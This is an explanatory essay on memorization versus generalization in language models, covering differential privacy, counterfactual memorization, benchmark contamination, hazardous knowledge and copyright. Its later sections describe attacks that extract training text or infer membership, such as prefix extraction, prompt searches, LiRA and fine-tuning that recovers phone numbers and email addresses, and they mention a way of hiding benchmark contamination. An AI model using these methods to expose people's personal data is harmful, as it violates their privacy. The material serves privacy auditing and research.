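# How privacy research, benchmark studies, hazard evaluations and copyright law separate generalizing from reproducing

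## What a model can keep from its training data

A large language model is a computer program that learns to produce text from a very large collection of existing text, called its training data. Most of what the model keeps from training is general, such as English grammar, the usual layout of a business letter, or a way to add two numbers. Researchers call this generalization. The model also keeps some specific content, which is called memorization, and it may output a paragraph of a newspaper article or a private person's address exactly as it appeared in the training data.

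The difference matters to four groups that otherwise have little to do with one another, and each has built its own tests. Privacy researchers want to know whether a model reveals records about the people in its data. Designers of benchmarks, the fixed sets of test questions that developers use to compare models, want to know whether a high score comes from ability or from answers that were in the training data. Safety evaluators look for knowledge that could help someone do serious damage, and copyright lawyers look for copies.

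### How a model gives a probability to a text

Before a model processes a text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The model is a network of simple computing units, and it consists of a long list of numbers, called weights, that set how strongly the units influence one another. During training, a program runs passages of the training data through the network, compares its prediction of each next token with the actual next token, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. Training does not put sentences in known places, so nobody can later open the model and look one up.

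A model also doesn't have room to keep all of its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model with 8 billion weights trained on 15 trillion tokens, or nearly two thousand tokens for every weight.

A trained model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) uses the example "once upon a". If the training data included fairy tales, "time" will probably get the highest probability. A separate procedure then picks a token. It may always take the most probable one (greedy decoding) or draw at random according to the probabilities. The chosen token joins the prompt, and the process repeats.

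The same numbers give a probability for a whole stretch of text. Suppose that after "once upon a" a model gives "time" a probability of 0.9. After "once upon a time" it gives "there" 0.5, and after "once upon a time there" it gives "lived" 0.4. The probability of all three tokens in that order is the product:

0.9 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.18

With random drawing, a hundred runs from the prompt "once upon a" would continue "time there lived" about eighteen times. In general, for tokens x₁ to xₙ after a prompt,

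P(x₁ … xₙ | prompt) = P(x₁ | prompt) × P(x₂ | prompt, x₁) × … × P(xₙ | prompt, x₁ … xₙ₋₁).

The joint probability of a series of tokens falls quickly as the series gets longer. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, calculate that fifty tokens at 90% each have a joint probability of about 0.5%, and a hundred such tokens about 0.0027%. A long text with a high probability is therefore unusual and needs an explanation. In one example, they gave Meta's Llama 1 30B the opening of the sentence in *The Great Gatsby* about careless people who smash things up. The model assigned the remaining 32 tokens, word for word, a probability of 35.2%, which requires an average of about 97% per token. The sentence is famous and many websites quote it, so Cooper and colleagues do not claim that the model got it from a copy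 of the novel.

### Memorization, generalization and extraction

A model can assign a high probability to text it hasn't memorized. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* (2026) gives the example of generic text such as "I look forward to hearing from you", which a model will give a high probability whether or not any particular letter was in its training data. A similar problem arises with arithmetic. Morris and colleagues imagine a training example that asks for 2 to the power of 100 and gives the 31-digit answer. A model that later outputs those digits may have stored them or done the multiplication.

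Memorization is therefore the information a model holds about specific training examples beyond what the general pattern of the data would give it. Generalization is performance or knowledge that extends to cases outside the training data. By these definitions, the 31 digits count as memorized only to the extent that the model could not have worked them out.

Cooper and Grimmelmann, who write for lawyers, use a narrower definition. They say a model has memorized a piece of training data when someone can reconstruct from the model a near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. In one of their examples, researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion only the name Ann Graham Lotz, and it returned a slightly grainy version of a photograph of her from its training data, which is memorization. In another, a DALL·E 3 user obtained a picture of Darth Vader having a bicycle accident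 in the English town of Telford. No such picture existed before, so Cooper and Grimmelmann class it as generalization, even though the character is familiar. Isolated facts and fragments can fall outside their definition and still count as memorized under the wider one.

A text is a member if it was in the training data and a non-member if it was not. Near-copies are harder to classify. If the training data contained a song verse with a comma in the second line, the same verse without the comma could be called either one. Before counting either, researchers have to decide how much a text can differ from the training data and still be a member.

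Extraction means prompting a model to output a training text it has memorized. Researchers usually supply the beginning of the text and check whether the model continues with the rest. Success is good evidence of memorization when the text is long and distinctive and the prompt does not give it away. The prompt matters because, as Morris and colleagues point out, people can coerce a language model into outputting almost any string. The crudest method is to paste the string into the prompt and ask for it back. Failure is weaker evidence that the model has not memorized the text, since another prompt might have worked. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveys the definitions that researchers use. These differ on whether the output must match the text exactly or can paraphrase it, and on whether the test is what a prompt can extract or what changes when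 the example is missing from training. The survey lists how to tell useful generalization from memorization as an open question.

### What stands in the data and what follows from it

So far "content" has meant strings of text, but a model also produces things that no training text contains. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) divides the possibilities as follows.

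Bogen and colleagues distinguish observed information, latent information and higher-order concepts. Observed information appears literally in the training data, as in the sentence "Susan's phone number is 555-123-4567". Latent information is not stated anywhere in the data, but someone can infer it from what is. For example, if one document mentions that Carlos is going to Susan's house for a birthday party on Thursday, and another mentions that Susan lives in Philadelphia, someone can infer that Carlos will be in Philadelphia on Thursday. The inference may be wrong, since Carlos might join by video call. Higher-order concepts are large combinations of observed and latent information that form a coherent idea or skill, such as Spiderman, justice or the ability to reason mathematically. Bogen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say where a complicated inference ends and a concept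 begins, and they treat the two as parts of one spectrum.

A model can memorize only observed information. It produces latent information and concepts by generalizing. Observed information in its output isn't always memorized, though, because a model can sometimes work out something that was also in its training data, as with the power of two.

The division matters most for unlearning, which means changing a trained model so that it no longer has, or no longer shows, some content or ability. Interest in unlearning grew out of European data protection law, which gives people a right to have their personal data erased. Bogen and colleagues, who doubt that unlearning does what its advocates hope, distinguish removal from suppression. The surest form of removal is to take the unwanted text out of the training data and train a new model from scratch, but this directly addresses only observed information.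 Suppression leaves the training data unchanged and makes certain outputs less likely, through further training or a filter between the model and the user. It can also target concepts, but the information may remain in the weights.

### Four items in one training corpus

Imagine a training corpus, collected from the web, with these four items somewhere among its billions of documents:

- Susan's phone number, which a sports club once put on its contact page;
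- a programming puzzle with its solution, from a forum, which is also a question in a well-known benchmark;
- a verse of a song still under copyright, which stands on hundreds of lyrics sites;
- a passage of hazardous technical knowledge.

Privacy research is concerned with disclosure of the phone number. A stranger could prompt the model and get a way to reach Susan that she never gave him. *Beyond Disclosure* (2026) notes that researchers got GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to reproduce real people's contact details from its training data. Learning the general pattern of phone numbers does not cause this harm. A model that has learned only the pattern of American phone numbers gives each of the ten digits a probability of about one in ten, so the whole number gets about one in ten billion. (Area codes make the first digits easier to guess, but not enough to matter.) If the model gives Susan's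 number a probability of even 1% after the words "Susan's phone number is", it holds information about that particular number.

Bogen and colleagues describe a harder case for privacy, in which a model was never trained on a certain person's records. A user types in some public facts about the person, and the model infers a health condition from its data on similar people. The person loses some privacy without the model copying any of their records.

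People who build benchmarks or rely on their scores worry that the programming puzzle will make a model look more capable than it is. A model that has stored the solution will pass the question and may then fail on the next puzzle of the same kind, after a customer has trusted it with real work. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) warns that evaluations that do not separate memorization from generalization may overstate what a system can safely do in deployment. The problem is that reproduction is mistaken for generalization, which the benchmark was supposed to measure. Nobody is hurt by the stored solution itself or minds if the model outputs it. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026), on models that write program code, describes generalization as finding the underlying patterns and using them to produce something new. Training has succeeded if the model has learned a method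 from the puzzle that works on other puzzles.

The verse falls under copyright law. Its owner fears that the model will output copies that nobody has paid for, and perhaps that the model is itself a copy. The problem is again reproduction, and near-copies count because courts ask whether two works are substantially similar in their expression. The law does not protect the facts and ideas in the verse, so a model may learn from it how a ballad rhymes. The verse is probably the most likely of the four items to be memorized word for word, because repetition strengthens memorization. Xiong and colleagues report an experiment in which models trained on the original data output about ten times as much memorized text as models trained after duplicates were removed. Memorization still varies widely between works. Cooper and colleagues tested 14 models on 200 books and found that most of the models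 had not memorized most of the books, but Llama 3.1 70B had memorized nearly all of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

Hazardous knowledge is different because the exact wording doesn't matter. Safety evaluators fear that a model will let an untrained person do something that used to require an expert. The phrase in a 2023 US executive order, since rescinded, was "substantially lowering the barrier of entry for non-experts". A model may do that whether it recites a passage from its training data or explains the same material in its own words. Generalization is, if anything, the larger worry. Bogen and colleagues observe that much dangerous knowledge is latent, meaning that someone can piece it together from harmless material. They note that a high school chemistry course already contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules. A developer could therefore delete a hazardous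 passage from the training data and still end up with a model that can supply its content.

### Doing both with the same text

Theorists long expected, roughly, that a model would either memorize a text or generalize from it. Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, trace this idea to classical learning theory, which could guarantee that a model would generalize only if it was too small to memorize arbitrary data. Some evidence still fits the idea. Pham (2026), in *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, trained image generators on data sets of increasing size. With few images, the generators mostly returned their training images. As the number grew, they increasingly produced new images instead of copies.

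But that describes proportions across a whole model, and one model can still both memorize and generalize. Large networks can memorize completely random labels, and networks of the same design generalize well on real data. Everyday language needs both abilities. Farné and colleagues give the example of English verbs, where a model can apply a rule to turn "jump" into "jumped" but has to store "went" as the past of "go". They also built a mathematical version in which a hidden rule labels most of the training examples, the rest are labeled at random, and nothing marks which is which. The network must reproduce the random labels it has seen and apply the rule to new examples. With enough spare capacity one network can do both, although the settings that work best for the rule sometimes leave it unable to reproduce some of the random labels. The essay *Memorization vs. generalization in deep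 learning* adds that storing an exception can protect the rule. A model that stores the penguin separately doesn't have to change its general idea of a bird to fit it. Some theorists have proved that certain tasks require this sort of memorization.

A model can even memorize a fact and generalize from it. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) invented facts about fictional people, such as who somebody's mother is, and trained a small model to recite them by rote with a meaningless symbol in place of the relation. They then trained the model briefly on ordinary questions about half of the facts. After a single pass with one form of question, it answered correctly 76% of the time on the facts left out of this second stage. It could also answer in German, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese. More rote learning improved the results. In a run with a hundred facts about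 authors, accuracy on new wordings of the question was 35% after three rounds of recitation and 98% after ten.

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Memorization of Large Language Models in Logical Reasoning*, trained models on logic puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. The models solved nearly all of the easier training puzzles but failed many of them after a small change to one statement, as if they had memorized the answers. But training also raised their scores on puzzles they had not seen, including puzzles with more characters. So the programming puzzle in the imagined corpus may leave a model with both its solution and a usable method, and a correct answer to the benchmark question won't show which of them produced it.

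## Comparing models trained with and without a record

Privacy researchers accept that a data set may teach people things about a population. They object when what people learn depends on one person's record. Dwork (2011), one of the computer scientists who invented differential privacy, illustrates the distinction with a smoker called Mary. A study finds that smoking causes cancer, and Mary's insurance premiums rise. The finding has harmed her, but her premiums would have risen just as much if she had stayed out of the study. Dwork therefore blames the harm on the finding and not on Mary's participation. (Mary also benefits, because the news persuades her to join a program for giving up smoking.)

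The example suggests running the same analysis on two data sets that are identical except for Mary's record, then comparing the results. For a language model, the analysis is the entire training process and the result is the trained model. If leaving out the sports club's contact page would make the model worse at completing "Susan's phone number is", the model has learned something from Susan's record.

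### A limit on what one record can change

Training involves random choices, such as the order of the texts, so two runs on the same data produce slightly different models. The comparison therefore has to be between probabilities. Let A be a training procedure, and let D and D′ be two data sets that differ only in that one of them contains an extra record. The procedure is differentially private, with parameters ε (epsilon) and δ (delta), if for every such pair and every set S of possible results

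P(A(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(A(D′) is in S) + δ.

Here e is the constant, about 2.718. The smaller ε is, the closer the two probabilities must be. δ allows for rare exceptions, and designers usually keep it far below one divided by the number of records. If ε and δ were both zero, no record could make any difference, so the model could learn nothing from the data. The Harvard Privacy Tools Project's *Differential Privacy* emphasizes that the guarantee holds for any individual and any data set, however unusual the person's details are.

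Suppose an observer thinks there is a 1% chance that Susan's record was in the training data, and then examines the model. At ε = 1 and δ = 0, whatever the observer finds is at most 2.718 times as likely with her record as without it. The odds start at 1 to 99, so they can rise to 2.718 to 99 at most. As a probability that is

2.718 / (2.718 + 99) ≈ 2.7%.

This limit holds whatever the observer's skill or computing power, but it loosens quickly as ε grows. The same 1% suspicion could rise to about 7% at ε = 2, 60% at ε = 5 and 97% at ε = 8. These are upper limits, and a real observer may learn much less.

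### Training with clipped and noisy gradients

Developers usually obtain the guarantee with differentially private stochastic gradient descent (DP-SGD). In ordinary training, the program calculates a gradient for each example in a batch. A gradient is a list of numbers, one per weight, that gives the direction to move the weights so that the model predicts the example better. The program averages the gradients and moves the weights a little. An unusual text can have a very large gradient and move the weights a long way by itself.

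DP-SGD adds two operations to each training step. First, it clips each example's gradient, shrinking it to a fixed limit if it is longer, to cap each example's influence. Then it adds random noise, scaled to that limit, to the sum of the gradients. Someone who inspects the weights therefore cannot be sure whether a small shift came from a record or from the noise. Patterns that thousands of texts share survive because their gradients point in similar directions and add up. A separate calculation gives the total ε and δ over all the steps.

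Google used this method to train VaultGemma, a language model with one billion weights. *VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the largest open-weight model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google trained it on the same data as its earlier Gemma 2 models. Each of the 100,000 training steps used about 518,000 sequences, because a larger batch reduces the effect of the noise. The guarantee, ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰, protects each sequence of 1,024 tokens. When the team prompted the model with the beginnings of about a million training passages, they detected no memorization, whereas every earlier Gemma model without the guarantee had shown some.

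The privacy guarantee considerably reduced VaultGemma's quality. The table compares its scores, in percent, with those of a newer Google model of the same size and of GPT-2, from 2019, neither of which has such a guarantee.

| Benchmark | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science questions) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
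| TriviaQA (recalling facts) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as good as those ordinary training produced five years earlier. VaultGemma falls furthest behind Gemma 3 on trivia, where many of the answers probably appear in only a few training texts. Gemma 3 is also a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole gap between the two models.

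Adding privacy protection only during fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model on a smaller data set, takes less computation. *JAX-Privacy* (2026), which presents the software library behind VaultGemma, reports that Google has fine-tuned models with several billion weights this way. But private fine-tuning protects only the fine-tuning data, so the model can still output personal details it may have memorized from its original training data. Private pre-training, in turn, doesn't protect data added later by ordinary fine-tuning. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Noor, Lyu and Jiang (2026) fine-tuned VaultGemma without any protection on data that repeated certain email addresses and phone numbers 50 times. They then got the model to output 46% of them.

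### Measuring the effect of one text

Counterfactual memorization measures the effect a particular record had on a model, whereas differential privacy limits the effect of every possible record in advance. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, defined it for classifiers, which are models that attach a label such as "bird" to an example. His score is the probability that a model trained with an example gives it its recorded label, minus the same probability for a model trained without it. If the probability is 0.95 with the example and 0.10 without it, the score is 0.85, and the model trained with the example has memorized the label.

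Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, adapted the score to text. For a document x,

mem(x) = (average accuracy on x of models trained with x) − (average accuracy on x of models trained without x).

Accuracy here is the share of tokens in x that a model predicts correctly given the preceding tokens. Training a pair of models for each document, one with it and one without, would estimate the score directly but take an enormous amount of computation, and the random variation between any two training runs would be much larger than the effect of a single document. Zhang and colleagues instead took about two million documents from each of three text collections. For each collection, they trained 400 models, each on a random quarter of the documents. Each document was therefore in the training data of roughly 100 models and missing from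 the other 300, so the same 400 models could be used to score every document in the collection.

An old news item printed entirely in capital letters had one of the highest scores, 0.65, meaning that models trained on it predicted 65 percentage points more of its tokens than models that had not. A report about a suspended student in Texas scored 0.28. A notice about new stock options scored only 0.04, because a model could learn its wording from the many almost identical notices about other companies on the same website. Some of the most difficult documents, such as badly formatted text, also scored low, because even the models trained on them had failed to learn them.

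These models were small, with about 112 million weights each, and they went through their data 60 times. Developers of large models usually make far fewer passes, and memorization grows with every pass, so the scores do not transfer directly to current models. Repeating the measurement on a current model would take 400 training runs, which nobody is likely to do. *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization* proposes a substitute that needs only the finished model. It compares how probable a passage's ending is after its own beginning with how probable it is after beginnings drawn at random from other training texts. To check the substitute, the researchers trained 50 extra models per random seed, each without one of 50 passages. It correlated with the true counterfactual scores at 0.71, so it is useful for screening but not for deciding a single case.

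### Guessing whether a text was in the data

People outside the company that trained a model usually can't retrain it, but they can try to work out from its behavior whether a certain text was in the training data. Researchers call this membership inference. It can be harmful in itself, for example by revealing that someone is in a data set of patients with a particular disease. It can also be used to audit a privacy guarantee. If δ is zero, the share of members that any test correctly flags can be at most e^ε times the share of non-members that it wrongly flags. At ε = 1, a test that wrongly flags 1% of non-members can correctly flag at most about 2.7% of members.

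One of the strongest methods is the likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA. The attacker trains many reference models, some with the text and some without it, and records how well each kind predicts the text. The attacker then checks which group the target model resembles more. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (2025), Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues ran LiRA at a scale nobody had attempted before, with more than 4,000 reference models of up to a billion weights.

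Hayes and colleagues report their results as AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect test gives 1. With an ordinary amount of data and a single pass through it, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million weights, and the largest model's was only 0.553. Ten passes through the data raised the AUC for a 140-million-weight model to 0.797. For another model of that size, 287 of the 1,000 texts that LiRA rated most likely to be members were non-members.

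Even with an error rate like that, the share of a test's flags that are correct depends on how common members are among the texts under test. A test might flag 20% of members and 1% of non-members. If half of the texts are members, about 95% of its flags are correct. If only one text in a hundred is a member, about 17% are. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found a similar drop when it made members rarer and attacked models whose developers had used standard techniques against overfitting. LiRA's precision, which had looked nearly perfect under the usual test conditions, fell substantially, although its scores still ranked texts in a useful order.

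For larger models, researchers have to rely mostly on tests that need no retraining. In *OLMo-Detect*, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) compared 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in the training data (a "member"). They used OLMo 2, a family of models with up to 32 billion weights whose training data is public. They took non-members from the same sources as the members and matched the two groups for vocabulary and, where they could, for date and quality. Non-members had to have less than 20% of their 13-token runs in the training data. The best average AUC was 0.68, achieved by one of the simplest methods, which divides the model's error on a text by the text's compressed size. Detection improved between 1 and 13 billion weights and then leveled off.

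Results depend heavily on how well the members and non-members are matched. Many earlier studies took members from before a model's training cutoff and non-members from after it, and reported an AUC of around 0.8. A method can reach that score by detecting newer topics in the non-member texts, without detecting any memorization. When Shi and colleagues deliberately mismatched the two groups, the AUC of some methods shifted by as much as 0.42.

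A model may reveal private information even when a membership test gives a weak result, because an average over many texts can hide a few badly exposed ones. A strong result does not show that anyone can extract the text. Hayes and colleagues correctly identified 713 members but could not extract any of them with meaningful probability.

### Why accuracy can require memorization

Feldman gives a reason to doubt that memorization is just a flaw in current training methods, one that better methods could remove without making models less accurate. He starts by observing that real data has a long tail, meaning that a few kinds of example are very common and a great many are rare. A collection of bird pictures, for instance, contains many species photographed from many angles, and some combinations will occur only once.

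When the training data contains only one picture of some kind, memorizing its label is worthwhile if similar pictures will turn up when people use the model, but useless if none ever will. The learning algorithm cannot distinguish these cases from a single picture, so to do well on uncommon kinds that recur, it also has to memorize the labels of pictures whose kind never appears again.

Feldman turns this into an inequality:

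expected error ≥ lowest possible error + τ × (expected number of one-off examples the model gets wrong).

The factor τ depends on the size of the data set and how the frequencies are distributed. In his numerical example there are 50,000 kinds, the second most common is half as frequent as the first, the third is a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 training examples, τ is about 0.47/50,000, and about 17% of the examples are one-offs. In a problem with ten labels where the lowest possible error is about 15%, an algorithm that does not fit the one-offs loses about 7 percentage points of accuracy.

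The argument assumes that the algorithm is not given the frequency of each kind in advance and cannot infer the label of a one-off example from the rest of the data. It also assumes that learning one example helps with others of the same kind. Finally, the tail must be heavy enough, because not memorizing barely reduces accuracy if few kinds have a frequency of about 1/n, where n is the number of examples.

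Feldman's theorem concerns memorizing labels, such as the fact that a certain picture shows a bird, rather than memorizing the picture itself. *When is Memorization of Irrelevant Training Data Necessary for High-Accuracy Learning?* (Brown, Bun and colleagues, 2020) extended the result to whole examples. In one of the paper's problems, each example is a list of d zeros and ones. Examples in the same group share fixed values in a few positions, and the remaining positions are random. An algorithm that has seen only one member of a group cannot determine which positions are fixed, so it has to keep almost the entire list, including the random part, to recognize the next member.

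They prove that any algorithm close to the best possible accuracy on n such examples must satisfy

I(X; M | P) = Ω(nd).

The left side is how much information the model M gives about the training data X to someone who already knows P, the process that generated the data. General patterns therefore don't count. The right side is at least some constant fraction of all nd bits in the data. Brown and colleagues conclude that, in these problems, an accurate model must memorize the records most likely to be sensitive, namely the unique examples from small groups.

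The proof assumes that the groups are independent, which Brown and colleagues call a significant simplification for language or images. They expect weaker versions of the theorem to hold without this assumption. The theorem measures information in principle and does not establish whether an attacker could recover it, although Brown and colleagues did reconstruct one-off examples from simple neural networks. According to a 2025 survey, *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail*, it is unclear whether such results carry over to more typical data sets.

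More data can weaken the conflict. Feldman, Kornowski and Lyu (2025), in *Trade-offs in Data Memorization via Strong Data Processing Inequalities*, studied algorithms that see several examples of a group instead of one. In a problem with continuous measurements, the necessary memorization falls roughly in proportion to the number of examples, so ten examples require about a tenth as much as one. In Brown and colleagues' problem, each additional example cuts it by a factor of about four, because positions that vary between examples can be recognized as random.

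For Susan's phone number, the theorem's crucial assumption is that the learner can't distinguish useful details from useless ones. A developer often can, and software that deletes phone numbers before training removes little accuracy on anything people want from the model. Deletion helps less with a rare disease or an obscure historical event, because users may ask about the unusual details. Protecting privacy does reduce accuracy in these cases, and Feldman argues that the loss falls disproportionately on small subgroups, whose examples a private model is more likely to get wrong.

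### Repeated secrets and the unit of protection

Suppose the club prints Susan's number in every newsletter as well as on the original page, and other sites copy the newsletters. Removing any one of these pages would then change almost nothing, because the model could learn the number from the rest. Her number would have a low counterfactual score on every page, even if the model gave it to anyone who asked. Zhang and colleagues found that, among the roughly 38,000 news documents with near-copies in their data, the score tended to fall as the number of copies rose, with a correlation of −0.39. They wanted a measure that excludes common knowledge, such as the fact that Paris is in France, but this one can't distinguish a widely copied private number from a widely known fact.

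The guarantee of differential privacy weakens in a similar way. If it covers one record at a given ε, a person with k records is covered only at k times that ε. Google's team sampled some documents up to seven times for VaultGemma's training data, and its guarantee counts each repeat as a separate unit. For a passage in seven sequences, an ε of 2 becomes 14. The guarantee would then allow an observer's estimate of the chance that the passage was in the data to rise from 1% to above 99.9%.

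Noor and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma 2 2B on the same 50 email addresses and phone numbers, varying how often each appeared, then gave it the text that had preceded each one. It completed none of them after one appearance, 36% after five and 90% after ten. Their main experiment, with four models, included private training at ε = 5. None of 9,600 attempts succeeded, even for secrets that appeared 50 times. The formal guarantee for those secrets was ε = 250, which is no protection at all, so the noise protected them far more than the guarantee required, at least against the attacks they tried. This may be partly because the models learned less of everything. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the private version of Llama 3.2 1B scored 47%, against 79% for the ordinary one. VaultGemma dropped to 32%, about the same as guessing among the three possible answers.

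Choosing a larger unit can protect everything about a person at once. A hospital can do this if each record carries a patient number, but web text has no such labels. Susan's details may be in her own posts, a friend's blog and the club's newsletter, and a single page may mention dozens of people. Even the document is hard to use as a unit, because the software that prepares training data splits long documents into several sequences and packs short ones together. A larger unit also requires more noise for the same ε. A small reported ε may therefore guarantee little protection for the people mentioned most often in the training data.

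### Personal facts that a model works out

A model can reveal personal facts without having been trained on anything about the person, as with the inferred health condition that Bogen and colleagues describe. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) gave language models comments that real people had posted on Reddit and asked them to guess the writers' location, income, sex and other attributes. The best model's first guess was right about 85% of the time. In one example, the writer complains about waiting at an intersection for a "hook turn", a maneuver that drivers associate with Melbourne, and the model names the city.

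The writer's comment is in the prompt, and the model adds general knowledge about traffic rules and places. The same model trained without any of the writer's posts would very probably give the same answer, so counterfactual memorization would be close to zero. A model with a perfect differential privacy guarantee could also make the same guess, just as Mary's insurer could raise her premiums without her record. Under Dwork's distinction, this is learning about a population. But Mary's insurer at least had to know that she smoked, whereas the writer never meant to tell anyone where they live. A stranger with a language model can now find out with almost no effort, and the better the model generalizes, the more such facts it can infer.

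## Comparing how readily a model produces seen and unseen text

Measuring counterfactual memorization requires models trained with and without a text. Someone who suspects that a company's model has memorized a newspaper archive usually has only the finished model, but can still try to extract the articles from it. Researchers test for extraction in several ways and disagree about how much a successful extraction proves.

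### Three definitions of extraction

The usual test dates from work by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues in 2022. A researcher splits a passage from the training data, typically 100 tokens long, into a prefix and a suffix of equal length, then has the model continue the prefix by greedy decoding. If the output matches the suffix exactly, the passage counts as extracted. According to Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, this is the standard measure in research and in the reports that developers publish with new models. It works best on models that only continue text, because a chatbot tends to reply to the prefix instead.

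Greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, can miss passages that ordinary users would see. Suppose a model gives the correct first token of a 50-token suffix a probability of 45% and another token 55%, but after the correct first token it gives each of the remaining 49 a probability of 99%. Greedy decoding picks the wrong first token, so the test doesn't detect the passage. A user whose software samples tokens according to their probabilities would get the whole suffix more than a quarter of the time.

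Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, therefore count attempts. They call a passage (n, p)-discoverably extractable if n independent attempts with the prefix return the exact suffix at least once with probability p or more. If q is the probability that one attempt succeeds, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. As *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) works out, the number of attempts must satisfy

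n ≥ log(1 − p) / log(1 − q).

For q = 1% and p = 95%, n is 299. The evaluator can calculate this without making 299 attempts, because q is the product of the token probabilities, and one pass through the model gives them all. The greedy test is the special case in which n and p are both 1. The evaluator still has to choose n and p, and someone who runs a million prompts may extract a passage that a casual user will never see.

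Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) replaced the fixed prefix with a software search for the shortest prompt, even gibberish, that makes the model output a given text. They divide the length of the text by the length of the prompt, both in tokens, and treat the text as memorized if the ratio is above 1. They reason that a prompt shorter than the text cannot contain all of it, so the model must have supplied the rest. In their example, a four-token prompt produced the twelve tokens of "To be or not to be, that is the question", a ratio of 3.

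### Two opposite objections

All three definitions measure how easily a model outputs a given training text, so they can count a text as memorized when it is merely predictable. Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh give an example in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*: a model may well continue "The murder was committed by" with "John Doe", the usual placeholder name.

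This error is most likely with short texts. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026), a study of copyrighted books, counted every run of five or more matching words. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, object that the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. Longer matches can also be uninteresting. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) searched the training data of a one-billion-weight OLMo model for 25-token suffixes that the model could complete. It reports many, especially from software licenses and other boilerplate.

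The opposite objection is that a model can complete a text that was never in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced the next 25. The 1.6-billion-weight model did so for 151,598 documents. They then deleted every exact occurrence of these 50-token sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed up to about 40% of the deleted sequences.

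Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment with stricter deletion. When they removed every passage that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the new model still completed about 1% of the sequences, mostly simple patterns such as counting in Roman numerals. Under the weakest filter, the sequences still completed included famous quotations. They searched the data for a random selection of the completed sequences and found a near-copy of each, with a small difference that had kept it from being deleted. They found no case in which a model had creatively composed the missing text.

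In a second experiment, the researchers taught models texts that the training data did not contain. They chose passages of about 1,000 characters that were too new for the models to know, including part of a *New York Times* article and a Google blog post. They then produced up to 2,000 garbled versions of each passage. One method replaced about half the tokens with random ones, differently each time. After brief training on these versions, even a model with 0.5 billion weights could output one of the passages word for word. Cutting a passage into short overlapping pieces worked badly, but randomly switching letters between upper and lower case generally worked well. A dishonest developer could use such methods to train a model on benchmark questions and then truthfully report that no question appears in the training data.

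Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues reply that near-copies are members. They fix a tolerance, such as a maximum number of changed tokens, and count a text as a non-member only if nothing in the training data is within that distance. On their view, a model that completes a line of the US Constitution after someone deletes one exact version from the training data has memorized the line from the other versions. The two groups are closer on this point than the reply suggests, because Liu and colleagues also conclude that the problem is defining membership by shared runs of tokens. The tolerance rule has more trouble with the garbled versions, each of which has half its tokens replaced. None is within a small tolerance of the original, yet the model learned the entire passage from them together. No simple rule for comparing two texts seems to cover both cases.

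### Testing the same procedure on unseen texts

Running the extraction test on texts the model has never seen, as well as on training texts, addresses all these objections. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues show why with an obviously flawed procedure. They asked the chat version of OLMo 2 32B to repeat a text exactly and pasted the text into the prompt. The model reproduced 70.1% of 3,000 passages from Wikipedia entries in its training data, but it also reproduced 70.6% of 3,000 passages from entries that appeared after training, so the first figure is not evidence of extraction. Carlini and colleagues had noticed in 2021 that their own definition allowed prompts containing the target text, and they avoided the problem by using only short prompts.

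They also searched for the shortest prompt that would make Llama 2 13B favor a given text. For the 17-token line "You miss 100% of the shots you don't take", attributed to the hockey player Wayne Gretzky, they found a 14-token prompt, a ratio of 1.21. By Schwarzschild and colleagues' definition, the model has memorized the line. But they also found a 22-token prompt for a 23-token remark about worst-case scenarios, a ratio of 1.05. The basketball player Jalen Brunson made that remark during the 2026 NBA Finals, years after the model was trained.

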